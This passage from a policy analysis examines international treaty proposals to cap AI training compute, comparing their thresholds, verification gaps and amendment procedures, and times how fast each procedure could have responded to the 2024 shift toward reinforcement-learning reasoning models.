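This method works less well for reinforcement learning, because part of the computation goes into generating attempts at a problem. Those attempts are text, so chips with slow outside connections could produce them and send them to a smaller cluster for training. To an inspector, this would look like ordinary inference.

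A cap on all training plus the inference used to make training data would close that gap and also cover the data-generation route, where gains might compound. But inspectors would need to know why a developer ran a model and what happened to the output, since a developer can answer a customer's question today and train on the answer next year. Inspectors could more easily work backwards from each declared training run, asking what produced the data and adding that compute to the total. Developers of harmless systems, such as translation tools, would have to keep the same records. The records would be little use if the data came from a company outside the agreement.

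The broadest option is to cap total hardware capacity. The parties wouldn't have to change the cap's scope when methods changed, provided the new method ran on chips the cap already covered. Inspectors could count chips without knowing what the chips were used for. But the cap would restrict a hospital's diagnostic service as much as a dangerous experiment. It would also let a government switch all its chips from serving customers to training one model, so the agreement would still need a separate limit on training.

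For any cap on total FLOP, inspectors could use what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data centre logs its jobs, inspectors rerun some of them, and the operator shows that the remaining unexplained chip time is too short to have broken the cap. This is demanding when the cap is low. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at half their rated 16-bit speed, reach 10^24 FLOP in about 56 hours. If that were the cap, the operator would have to account for more than 99% of the chips' time over a year.

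### What the published proposals cap

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four concentrate on verification and leave the thresholds open. The other four give numbers:

- Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*
- Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)
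- Miotti and colleagues (2025), in *A Narrow Path*
- Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*

| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Post-training banned above (FLOP) | Processing speed banned above (FLOP/s) | Licence or monitoring required above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^23 | – | 10^22 FLOP, or 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | – | 10^19 | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 FLOP/s |
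| Aguirre | 10^27 | – | 10^20 | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP/s |

Only Scher and colleagues propose a separate numerical limit on post-training. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for changes that make a model more capable, however much compute those changes use. The other proposals may still cover reinforcement learning, because a limit on training can include it. A separate limit is most useful for existing models, because without one a developer could give a finished model a whole new allowance of training.

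The limits on processing speed come closest to a cap on hardware capacity. If they refer to 16-bit operations, 10^19 FLOP/s is about 10,000 H100s and 10^17 is about 100. Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10,000 H100s because their cooling equipment is large. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Inspectors could probably find a site that broke the speed bans, but they would need sales records, declarations or informants to find many sites that needed a licence. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public analysis, which assumes nobody is trying to hide the site.

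The proposed thresholds for banning training runs range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Even if negotiators agreed on the scope, they would still disagree widely about the threshold.

### Training in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues wrote their proposal as a treaty with fifteen articles, so a drafter can check how its parts work together. Article II defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and repeated self-play. The 2024 shift in training methods would therefore have required no change of scope. By Epoch AI's estimate, R1's reinforcement learning used about six times as much compute as the draft allows for post-training.

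The definition still leaves gaps. If a developer uses one model to generate text for training another, generating the text probably doesn't count, because it optimises nothing. The limits also apply to each run separately, and the draft has no rule for adding successive runs together. A developer could train the same model repeatedly, keeping each run below the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring begins. The EU's guidelines avoid this by adding further training to the original developer's total.

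A small cluster could also exceed the post-training limit without inspectors noticing. Owners may keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster, using 8-bit operations at half speed, could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. They consider two years slow enough to make prohibited training impractical. But on the same assumptions, the cluster would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 in just over ten weeks.

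Reducing the number of unmonitored chips would help only for a while. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in about two and a half years one H100 could do work that takes 16 today. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose restricting research that would make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train.

### Who notices, proposes and decides

The draft makes a permanent Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, responsible for noticing a shift. Before any training run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer must give this body its code, data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body would therefore see a new training method when a developer first proposed to use it at scale, probably months before a product appeared.

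Article XIII lets the technical body test models to judge whether the thresholds need revising, but only models from declared training or post-training within the agreement's limits. The most capable models at signing would predate the agreement, so the body could not require tests of them unless someone trained them further. Scher and colleagues note that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better. Article XIII should therefore also cover models that predate the agreement.

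Any party can recommend an amendment, but only the Executive Council can propose one. The council initially has two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. An amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees, without ratification or a vote by the other parties. This removes the longest wait in the Montreal Protocol's amendment procedure. But a country such as France or India would have to accept the result or leave, and to leave it must give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its larger AI clusters. Adding countries to the council would give them a say, but each would also get a veto.

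It is unclear whether smaller changes can take effect without the council's explicit approval. Under Article XIV, the technical body may change definitions and methods subject to a veto, which suggests that a change stands unless a council member objects. Under Article III, the body proposes such changes, which suggests that the council must approve them. Neither article sets a deadline for a veto. Drafters could resolve both problems by making a technical change take effect after 30 days unless a council member objects in writing.

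The Director-General can change some rules immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and either government can block approval. Article III doesn't specify whether a government can also use its veto during the thirty days, or whether the Director-General can repeat the measure when it expires. If the measure lapses and can't be repeated, a developer could avoid it by postponing a training run for a month.

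Requiring consensus makes it hard to weaken the thresholds quickly, as Scher and colleagues intended, but also hard to tighten them permanently. Loosening can even be easier than tightening, because the technical body can exempt activities such as medical technology and safety tests from the 10^24 limit, subject to a veto. Drafters who want tightening to be easier could let an emergency limit stay in force until both governments agree to lift it. Governments would probably accept this only with firm bounds, such as a rule that no emergency measure may cut a threshold by more than a factor of ten.

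Review conferences take place every three years, but leading developers adopted reasoning models within six months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the interval may need to be shorter. An expiry date would put more pressure on governments to revise. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, had a fifteen-year limit with a possible five-year extension. A much shorter limit could force governments to reconsider a compute cap, but if they failed to agree on one part of the cap, they would lose all of it.

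### Existing models and data centres

Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Their draft agreement doesn't withdraw these models, partly because many have downloadable weights. Companies may keep running them but may not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP in a single run.

Governments have 120 days to find and register every cluster larger than 16 H100s and bring it into a monitored site. Large data centres can stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips, but they can keep using them remotely.

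These terms make the agreement easier to accept because customers keep the services they already use. They also give developers an incentive to train as much as possible before the agreement takes effect, the same kind of incentive that China's HFC baseline created. An earlier cut-off, such as the day talks begin, would reduce this incentive, but governments would then need to decide what to do with models trained during the talks.

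### Whether the emergency power reaches inference

Article VII allows inspectors, cameras and measuring equipment inside data centres to ensure that nobody uses the chips for prohibited activities, such as large-scale training. Running an existing model is permitted, so inspectors would have no violation to report even if a company increased its inference a thousandfold.

Suppose the Director-General learns that a company is getting dangerous results by letting an old model work much longer on each problem. The emergency power covers three subjects, and none of them would stop the company:

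- The Director-General could lower the training thresholds in Article IV, but the company isn't training anything.
- Lowering the cluster size in Article V would bring more chips under inspection, but inspectors would still be looking for prohibited training.
- Changing the boundaries of restricted research under Article VIII could stop work on new inference techniques, but it wouldn't stop companies from using existing ones.

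The emergency power therefore doesn't cover an inference cap. It doesn't cover any part of Article VII, although Article XIII lists Article VII among the provisions whose thresholds may need revising based on the test results.

The ordinary powers come closer to capping inference. Under Article VII, the technical body can limit the chips' speed, their memory bandwidth or the connections between chips. Slower memory would reduce how much text a model could produce. But these restrictions are meant to help inspectors tell permitted inference from prohibited training, so a government could object if the technical body used them to limit inference. Under Article VI, the council can limit annual chip production, but this would take several years to slow the growth of inference. A direct cap on inference would probably change the purpose of Article VII, which requires an amendment under Article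 XIV.

Scher and colleagues deliberately left inference uncapped because, in August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for their inference to bring superintelligence much closer, and that monitoring it would require more invasive measures. The judgement about capability needs rechecking before anyone signs, because Anthropic reports that Claude now writes most of the company's code. Writing code is much closer to AI development than answering customers' questions is, though it isn't the same as making research discoveries.

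Barnett, who also worked on the draft, explains that waiting is risky because a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a model is dangerous in ordinary use, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters, and a limit on inference at monitored sites would do little. If it becomes dangerous only with a very large amount of inference, such a limit would be useful, because inspectors could concentrate on large clusters that the agreement already covers.

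Drafters could add an inference limit to Article VII, set high enough at first not to restrict any existing service, and add Article VII to the emergency list. The Director-General could then lower the limit, whose definition both governments would already have accepted. Either government could still end the measure after thirty days.

### A majority in place of a veto

A related draft treaty appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. Under Article XIV of the draft, any party can propose an amendment. The treaty's technical secretariat can change definitions and methods if a majority of the Executive Council votes in favour, and this power covers everything from training to research restrictions. Changes to the voting procedures require an amendment.

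On a council of two, a majority means both members, so each would have a veto. On a council of seven, four members would be enough, and the United States or China could be outvoted. No single government could then block a technical revision, but neither of those two is likely to let others decide how much computation its main AI companies may use. Requiring separate majorities, as the Montreal Protocol does, among states with large AI industries and among the rest might be easier to accept, but if the first group had only two members, each would again have a veto.

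### Broad scope, a fast clause or no treaty

Supporters of a broad scope can argue that states should agree on limits before anyone depends on the activity. The failure to limit multiple warheads in 1972 supports this argument. A generous inference limit barely constrains companies at first and gives the parties something they can tighten later. Scher and colleagues take this approach to training and research, though not to inference. They define AI broadly because they fear that a ban on machine learning alone would encourage researchers to look for methods outside the definition.

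The main drawback is that negotiators must define future methods in advance, and the dispute over intrusion software shows how long bad wording can take to correct. A broad text may also take longer to negotiate, and until it is agreed, training remains uncapped too.

Al Ramiah and colleagues favour a training cap with a fast revision procedure. A panel of experts would meet regularly and use a wide range of capability tests to choose the new cap, and regulators would have the power to change it quickly. If a model matched the scores of last year's best model with a third of the training compute, the panel could divide the cap by three and add a safety margin, because the tests are imprecise. This would let states start with the activity that is easiest to inspect and avoid restricting inference before they know whether they need to.

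The revision clause deals well with gains in training efficiency but poorly with inference. More inference can raise a model's score without any improvement in training, so the panel would have to test models with a fixed amount of inference. Even then, the panel could lower the training cap but not extend it to inference. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the European Commission's power to change its threshold as an example of fast revision, but the Commission has apparently not used it. A treaty could avoid such delays by making the panel's number take effect automatically unless governments reject it.

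A broad scope combined with a fast revision clause is stronger than either alone. The riskiest design is a narrow scope with a fast clause that can change only numbers. The parties would then need a slow amendment procedure to respond to the kind of shift that happened in 2024, even though the treaty text may look flexible.

Sceptics can argue that these drafting choices matter little because governments don't agree that a cap is needed. Scher and colleagues, who propose the treaty, conceded that in 2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt AI development, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of the paper, still found no political will for an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes building controls into AI chips but acknowledges that nothing could stop a country with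 its own chip industry from making chips without them. Sceptics could conclude that governments should rely on domestic rules and chip controls, which they can change without a rival's consent.

Political disagreement delayed the HFC amendment and the rules on enrichment technology far more than any waiting period did, which is a good reason not to make safety depend on a treaty alone. But domestic rules don't bind a rival country, and procedure still matters once governments agree. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments, for example, take effect faster than its amendments, which countries must ratify.

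The text may also be worth preparing early. Barnett considers states' refusal to accept inspections reversible, but the effects of inference scaling and new methods almost impossible to reverse. If he is right, governments could become willing to sign only after those effects have set in, and a finished draft would save them time. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with smaller steps, including secure communication channels, advance notice of large training runs and annual confidential reports. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would fit the early part of that plan.

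### Predictability and delegated power

Fast revision can make it harder for companies to plan. They order chips and sign data-centre contracts years in advance, and a limit that an official can change overnight makes those investments riskier. Fast revision may also encourage developers to train large models before the next change. The American controls on the H20 chip show that officials can use such powers unpredictably, both to tighten limits and to loosen them.

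Drafters can limit this problem without slowing every change. They could publish the formula for routine revisions, set a maximum change per year and give companies several months' notice. Emergency measures could take effect without notice but expire soon unless governments renewed them. Companies would then know the range of possible limits, though not the exact number. Knowing the range would not help much if a new method were so dangerous that governments had to go beyond it.

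Legislatures may also refuse to hand this power to an international body. If the Director-General lowered a threshold, American companies would face a new restriction that Congress had not voted on. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court refused to treat a later decision on methyl bromide by the Montreal Protocol's parties as enforceable US law, partly because that would raise constitutional problems. A US veto would not fully answer the objection, since the president's representative, rather than Congress, would probably exercise it.

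Legislatures do accept narrower delegations, such as the European Commission's power to adjust the EU's compute threshold. Congress could pass a law requiring the Commerce Department to enforce any treaty limit within a stated range, and decide on any limit outside that range itself. To cover an inference cap, the law would have to define inference from the start. Otherwise, the treaty body could adopt a cap within thirty days, while American companies waited for Congress to decide whether it applied to them.

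## Running the 2024 shift through each procedure

Suppose a treaty that caps only pretraining is in force on 1 January 2024, with the United States and China among its parties. OpenAI releases o1-preview on 12 September, and the parties try to extend the cap to reinforcement learning. Under the fastest procedure, the wider cap could bind developers in December 2024. Under a Montreal-style amendment, it might not bind them until early 2028, and then only in countries that have ratified the amendment.

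### Assumptions

I assume officials take three months to notice the shift and agree on a proposal, which they submit on 12 December 2024. The parties meet once a year, on 15 November, so the proposal just misses the 2024 meeting. I assume they adopt it at the first meeting that can consider it. I also assume nobody disputes the definition of reinforcement learning, which is optimistic.

Annual meetings are realistic for a treaty of this kind. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty, has its parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute threshold, starting one year after the treaty enters into force. In this example, the first review would fall on 1 January 2025, ten and a half months before the assumed November meeting. But the parties would be reviewing the threshold, so they might still need another procedure to add a new activity.

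The other inputs come from the precedents:

- A Montreal-style adjustment needs six months' notice before the meeting and takes effect eight to ten months after adoption. It works only if the treaty already lists reinforcement learning, with some limit on it.
- A Montreal-style amendment needs the same notice and takes 19 to 27 months to enter into force.
- A Wassenaar-style list change reaches national law about 11 months after adoption. If one state blocks it, the others need 22 months to adopt the rule themselves, as the EU did the first time.
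- Tacit acceptance takes 18 to 24 months from adoption.
- A change to an annex like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention takes 360 days from the proposal and needs no annual meeting unless a party objects.
- An emergency order takes effect at once and lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

Governments write a list change into national law after they adopt it, so the 11 months include that step. For the other procedures, the calculation assumes governments prepare their rules during the waiting period. The emergency order has no waiting period, so national regulators must already have the power to enforce it.

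The order also has to be broader than the one that Scher and colleagues drafted, which can change thresholds but can't redefine training.

### The dates

| Date | Months since o1-preview | Progress of the shift | Wider cap binds under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | 2.3 | First rival claims similar results | |
| 12 December 2024 | 3 | | Emergency order, if both governments confirm it |
| 20 January 2025 | 4.3 | Anyone can download a comparable model | |
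| 24 February 2025 | 5.4 | At least four of five leading developers have adopted reasoning models | |
| 9 July 2025 | 9.9 | xAI claims reinforcement learning at pretraining scale | |
| 7 December 2025 | 15 | | Annex change, no objection |
| End of March to early November 2026 | 19–26 | Limiting inference for customers becomes much harder | |
| 14 May 2026 | 20 | | Annex change, one objection |
| July to September 2026 | 22–24 | | Montreal-style adjustment |
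| October 2026 | 25 | | Consensus list, no blocking state |
| May to November 2027 | 32–38 | | Tacit acceptance |
| June 2027 to February 2028 | 33–41 | | Montreal-style amendment, for states that have ratified |
| September 2027 | 36 | | Consensus list with a blocking state, for willing states only |

Only the emergency order would become binding before most of the leading developers had adopted reasoning models. It would do so less than six weeks before DeepSeek released R1's weights, and DeepSeek had already shown a preview by then, so it had probably done much of the training. All the other procedures would finish after xAI's claim about Grok 4.

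A limit on future reinforcement-learning runs could still have worked in late 2026, when the annex change, the adjustment and the unblocked list would all have been in force. Tacit acceptance would have left developers free to expand reinforcement learning for at least 22 months after Grok 4, and it is too early to know whether a limit would still work in 2027 or 2028.

The parties have less time if they also want to limit inference for customers. If nobody objected, an annex change would become binding before limiting that inference became much harder. With one objection, the annex change would fall in the 19-to-26-month range, as the adjustment and the consensus list already do, and the estimate is too rough to tell whether these three would be in time. The remaining procedures would be too late.

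Tacit acceptance is slow for a procedure that the IMO adopted to speed up amendments. Most of the delay is the wait after adoption, which drafters can shorten. If a compute treaty treated silence as consent but set a six-month wait, the cap would bind in mid-May 2026, about a year sooner than under the IMO's rules for ship safety.

The adjustment could also take longer than the table shows, because the parties can choose a later date for it to take effect. In 1995 they delayed the new weight for methyl bromide until 1 January 1997, almost 13 months after adoption, according to the United Nations notice. With the same delay, the cap would take effect in December 2026.

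The date the amendment enters into force is a poor guide to when China and the United States, the two countries that matter most, would ratify it. If each took as long as it did with the Kigali Amendment, China would ratify in July 2030 and the United States in November 2031.

A state that blocked the wider cap would never be bound by it. The willing states could move faster if they already had a procedure for going ahead without that state. If this took seven months, as the EU's second round did, they could have the wider cap in force by June 2026. But if the blocking state were the United States or China, the cap would not cover many of the developers it was meant to restrain.

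The emergency order depends on two governments agreeing by 11 January 2025, nine days before the inauguration of the president who revoked the US compute threshold. Domestic law could also delay the cap. If regulators had no power to enforce the order and legislators needed eight months to grant that power, as long as the EU took to pass its 2026 changes to the AI Act, the cap would bind companies from August 2025 instead of December 2024.

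Even governments that have time to prepare may apply a change late. Canada apparently applied the Novichok listings eight months after they entered into force. In a country with a similar delay, the annex change would take 23 months instead of 15, and companies could shift work there in the meantime.

### Changing the inputs

The next table shows how many months pass between o1-preview's release and a binding cap if officials take a year to notice the shift, or if the parties disagree for a year before adopting the change. For the annex change, the year of disagreement begins when an objection sends the proposal to the November 2025 conference, which postpones the proposal. For the emergency order, the year begins when the order lapses.

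| Procedure | Original assumptions | Notice after 12 months | A year of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | 3 | 12 | 16 |
| Annex change | 15 | 24 | 32 |
| Montreal-style adjustment | 22–24 | 34–36 | 34–36 |
| Consensus list | 25 | 37 | 37 |
| Tacit acceptance | 32–38 | 44–50 | 44–50 |
| Montreal-style amendment | 33–41 | 45–53 | 45–53 |

Under the procedures that depend on an annual meeting, noticing the shift nine months later adds twelve months to the delay. A proposal submitted in September 2025 is too late to give six months' notice for that November's meeting, so it has to wait for the next year's. Noticing the shift sooner wouldn't help, because the deadline for the November 2025 meeting is 15 May, eight months after o1-preview. Officials who submitted an adjustment on the day of the release would get the same result as officials who took until early May. The consensus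 list has an earlier deadline, about five months after the release.

A special meeting would make early notice worthwhile. If the parties met on 12 June 2025, as soon as the six-month notice period ended, an adjustment would bind between February and April 2026, 17 to 19 months after o1-preview's release. That would be just early enough for a limit on customers' inference.

Suppose the next shift spreads in half the time. Most leading developers adopt the new method within 2.7 months, before officials have made a proposal. Reinforcement learning, or whatever replaces it, reaches the scale of pretraining in five months. Limiting the service that customers buy becomes much harder after about 9½ to 13 months. The emergency order is the only procedure that finishes by then, and it still comes too late to stop the method from spreading.

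Political disagreement changes the result most. If the two governments disagreed for just one year, only the emergency order would take effect in time to limit customers' inference. That order would expire in January 2025, and developers would be free of it until the governments agreed in January 2026. A faster shift would rule out the same procedures, but there is some practical limit to how fast a shift can happen and no obvious limit to how long governments can disagree. States took seven years to agree on HFCs and slightly longer on enrichment technology. A seven-year disagreement would delay the Montreal-style adjustment until 2033.

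Drafters have more control over what the treaty covers at signing. If it lists reinforcement learning from the start, the parties can use an adjustment instead of an amendment, which saves 9 to 19 months and binds every party. A cap that already restricted reinforcement learning would need no revision for this shift.

### What a cap would have changed

With a cap on pretraining, developers might have released the first reasoning model sooner, perhaps while governments were still negotiating. The negotiators could then have covered reinforcement learning before anyone signed.

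A strict cap could also have slowed the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that pretraining DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A cap of 10^25 would have allowed that run, but their own limit of 10^24 would have forbidden it, and DeepSeek would have had to start from a weaker model. The example therefore fits a loose cap better than a strict one.

The proposal itself might have changed what companies did. If states had announced a plan in December 2024 to limit reinforcement learning, some investors might have held back, which would have given the parties more time. Developers might equally have hurried to finish large training runs before the limit took effect, and there is no way to date either effect.

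The signs of entrenchment are just as uncertain, because they come from a market without a cap. A company that could not pretrain larger models might have earned less and signed fewer contracts. It might also have relied more on selling inference and therefore opposed a limit on inference earlier.

### Failed and forgotten revisions

The waiting periods in this example come from revisions that eventually took effect. Failed revisions have no waiting period to put in the table, and they attract less attention. Even the IMO, whose tacit acceptance procedure is often cited as a model, has had amendments stall for years when governments had to accept them explicitly.

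The clearest cases are amendments to the IMO's founding convention. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization*, members adopted one on 4 November 1993, and it entered into force nine years later. The United Nations registered another, adopted on 7 November 1991, only in December 2008. A further set, adopted in December 2021 to enlarge the organisation's council, needed 117 acceptances and had 11 by January 2025, according to PortNews. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* lists a 1971 amendment to an older oil-pollution treaty, covering ships' tanks, as still not in force.

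A compute amendment adopted in November 2025 would take effect in November 2034 if it moved at the pace of the 1993 amendment. These changes mostly concerned how an organisation was run, and governments had little reason to hurry. Governments worried about AI would probably act faster, but these cases show that an amendment can take longer than 41 months.

### Data from many treaties

We could not find a dataset that measures how long revisions take, from the first public sign to national law, across many treaties. Some studies measure parts of that period.

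Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* gives dates for 50 treaties. For the 21 that are not mainly about intellectual property, the median time from agreement to entry into force is 1.86 years, or about 22 months, which is close to the middle of the 19 to 27 months assumed for an amendment. The mean is 3.42 years, so a few treaties took far longer than the rest. For the 29 intellectual-property treaties, the median is 3.56 years. These figures cover whole treaties rather than amendments, and they exclude treaties that never entered into force.

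A larger study, *Checking for Updates* (Laurens, Hollway and Morin, 2023), examined 371 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015. By the end of 2015, the parties had formally changed 141 of them (38%). Some of the other 230 may have needed no change, but the unchanged treaties include the 1977 convention against the military use of environmental modification, even though researchers have since developed new techniques for modifying the environment.

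Laurens and colleagues measured the time from each treaty's signature, or from its latest change, to the next change, and estimated which features went with more frequent changes. Treaties with their own rules for amendments were about twice as likely to change at any given time as treaties without them. For amendments alone, excluding new protocols, the ratio was about five. Regular meetings of governments also seemed to go with more frequent changes, although that result depended on how the researchers handled a few treaties with very many changes. MARPOL, where amendments can pass by tacit acceptance, changed most often.

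They found no sign that advisory committees or public participation made changes more frequent. This is a warning for treaties that rely on an expert panel to keep a compute cap up to date, since experts can report a problem without governments acting on it. Treaties changed more often when fewer of the original signatories had ratified them, perhaps because governments revised them to win over the missing states, as they did by adding a fund to the Montreal Protocol.

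These are correlations, and governments that expect to revise a treaty may be more likely to include rules for doing so. The study also leaves out informal changes, such as decisions parties make at their meetings. Its results are probably optimistic for a compute treaty, because states amend environmental treaties more often than other kinds.

The wildlife trade provides the closest measure of the whole delay, including the time before anyone makes a proposal. States restrict trade in threatened species by listing them under the CITES treaty. A separate scientific body keeps the Red List, which assesses each species' risk of extinction. Princeton SPIA's *Delays in Banning Wildlife Trade Put Hundreds of Species at Risk* (2019) describes Eyal Frank and David Wilcove's comparison of the two lists for 958 species that the Red List identified as endangered by international trade. About 62% had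 waited up to 19 years for CITES protection or were still waiting after as long as 24. Another 36% had protection before they appeared on the Red List.

Challender, Hoffmann and colleagues replied in *Don't overlook CITES criteria* that the two lists use different criteria and that a species on the Red List may not qualify for CITES if trade is only a minor threat to it. Some of the gaps are therefore not delays, and the 62% is an upper estimate of the share of species that had to wait too long. A compute treaty would face the same question whenever a new method raised test scores, since better scores alone wouldn't prove that states needed to limit the method.

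These sources support the amendment dates as typical of a successful revision, but they also suggest that the example is too optimistic in assuming that every proposal passes at its first meeting. The dates in the main table are therefore best read as those of a fairly smooth revision.

### Checking a draft clause

A drafter can run the same test on any revision clause by choosing a start date and counting the months. These questions cover the points that changed the result most:

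- How long does the clause take if the timing is unlucky? With an annual meeting and six months' notice, a proposal that just misses the deadline waits 18 months for a decision.
- Can the parties add an activity by the same procedure they use to change a number?
- Can they meet or vote between annual meetings, and who can call the vote?
- What happens if a government objects, and what happens if it simply doesn't reply?
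- Does an emergency limit stay in force while governments negotiate, or does it lapse?
- Can national regulators enforce a revised limit on the day it takes effect?
- Must developers report reinforcement learning and inference before either is capped? Without those figures, officials may not notice a shift until the new products are on sale.
- Have governments practised using the clause? *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would have each state develop and test plans for stopping a dangerous training run or withdrawing access to a model.

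Once the treaty is in force, some signs should prompt the parties to propose a revision without waiting for the next scheduled review:

- Models improve quickly while their declared pretraining compute stays level or falls.
- A second developer reproduces the result, especially if it releases the weights.
- Reinforcement learning reaches a tenth of the compute that a leading developer uses for pretraining. At the rate of growth between o1 and o3, the two would be equal four months later.
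- Developers sign long contracts for chips or data centres that only the uncapped activity needs.
- The parties lower the pretraining cap every year but postpone the same proposal to widen it.
- Governments begin to limit the new activity under their own laws because they no longer expect the treaty body to do it.
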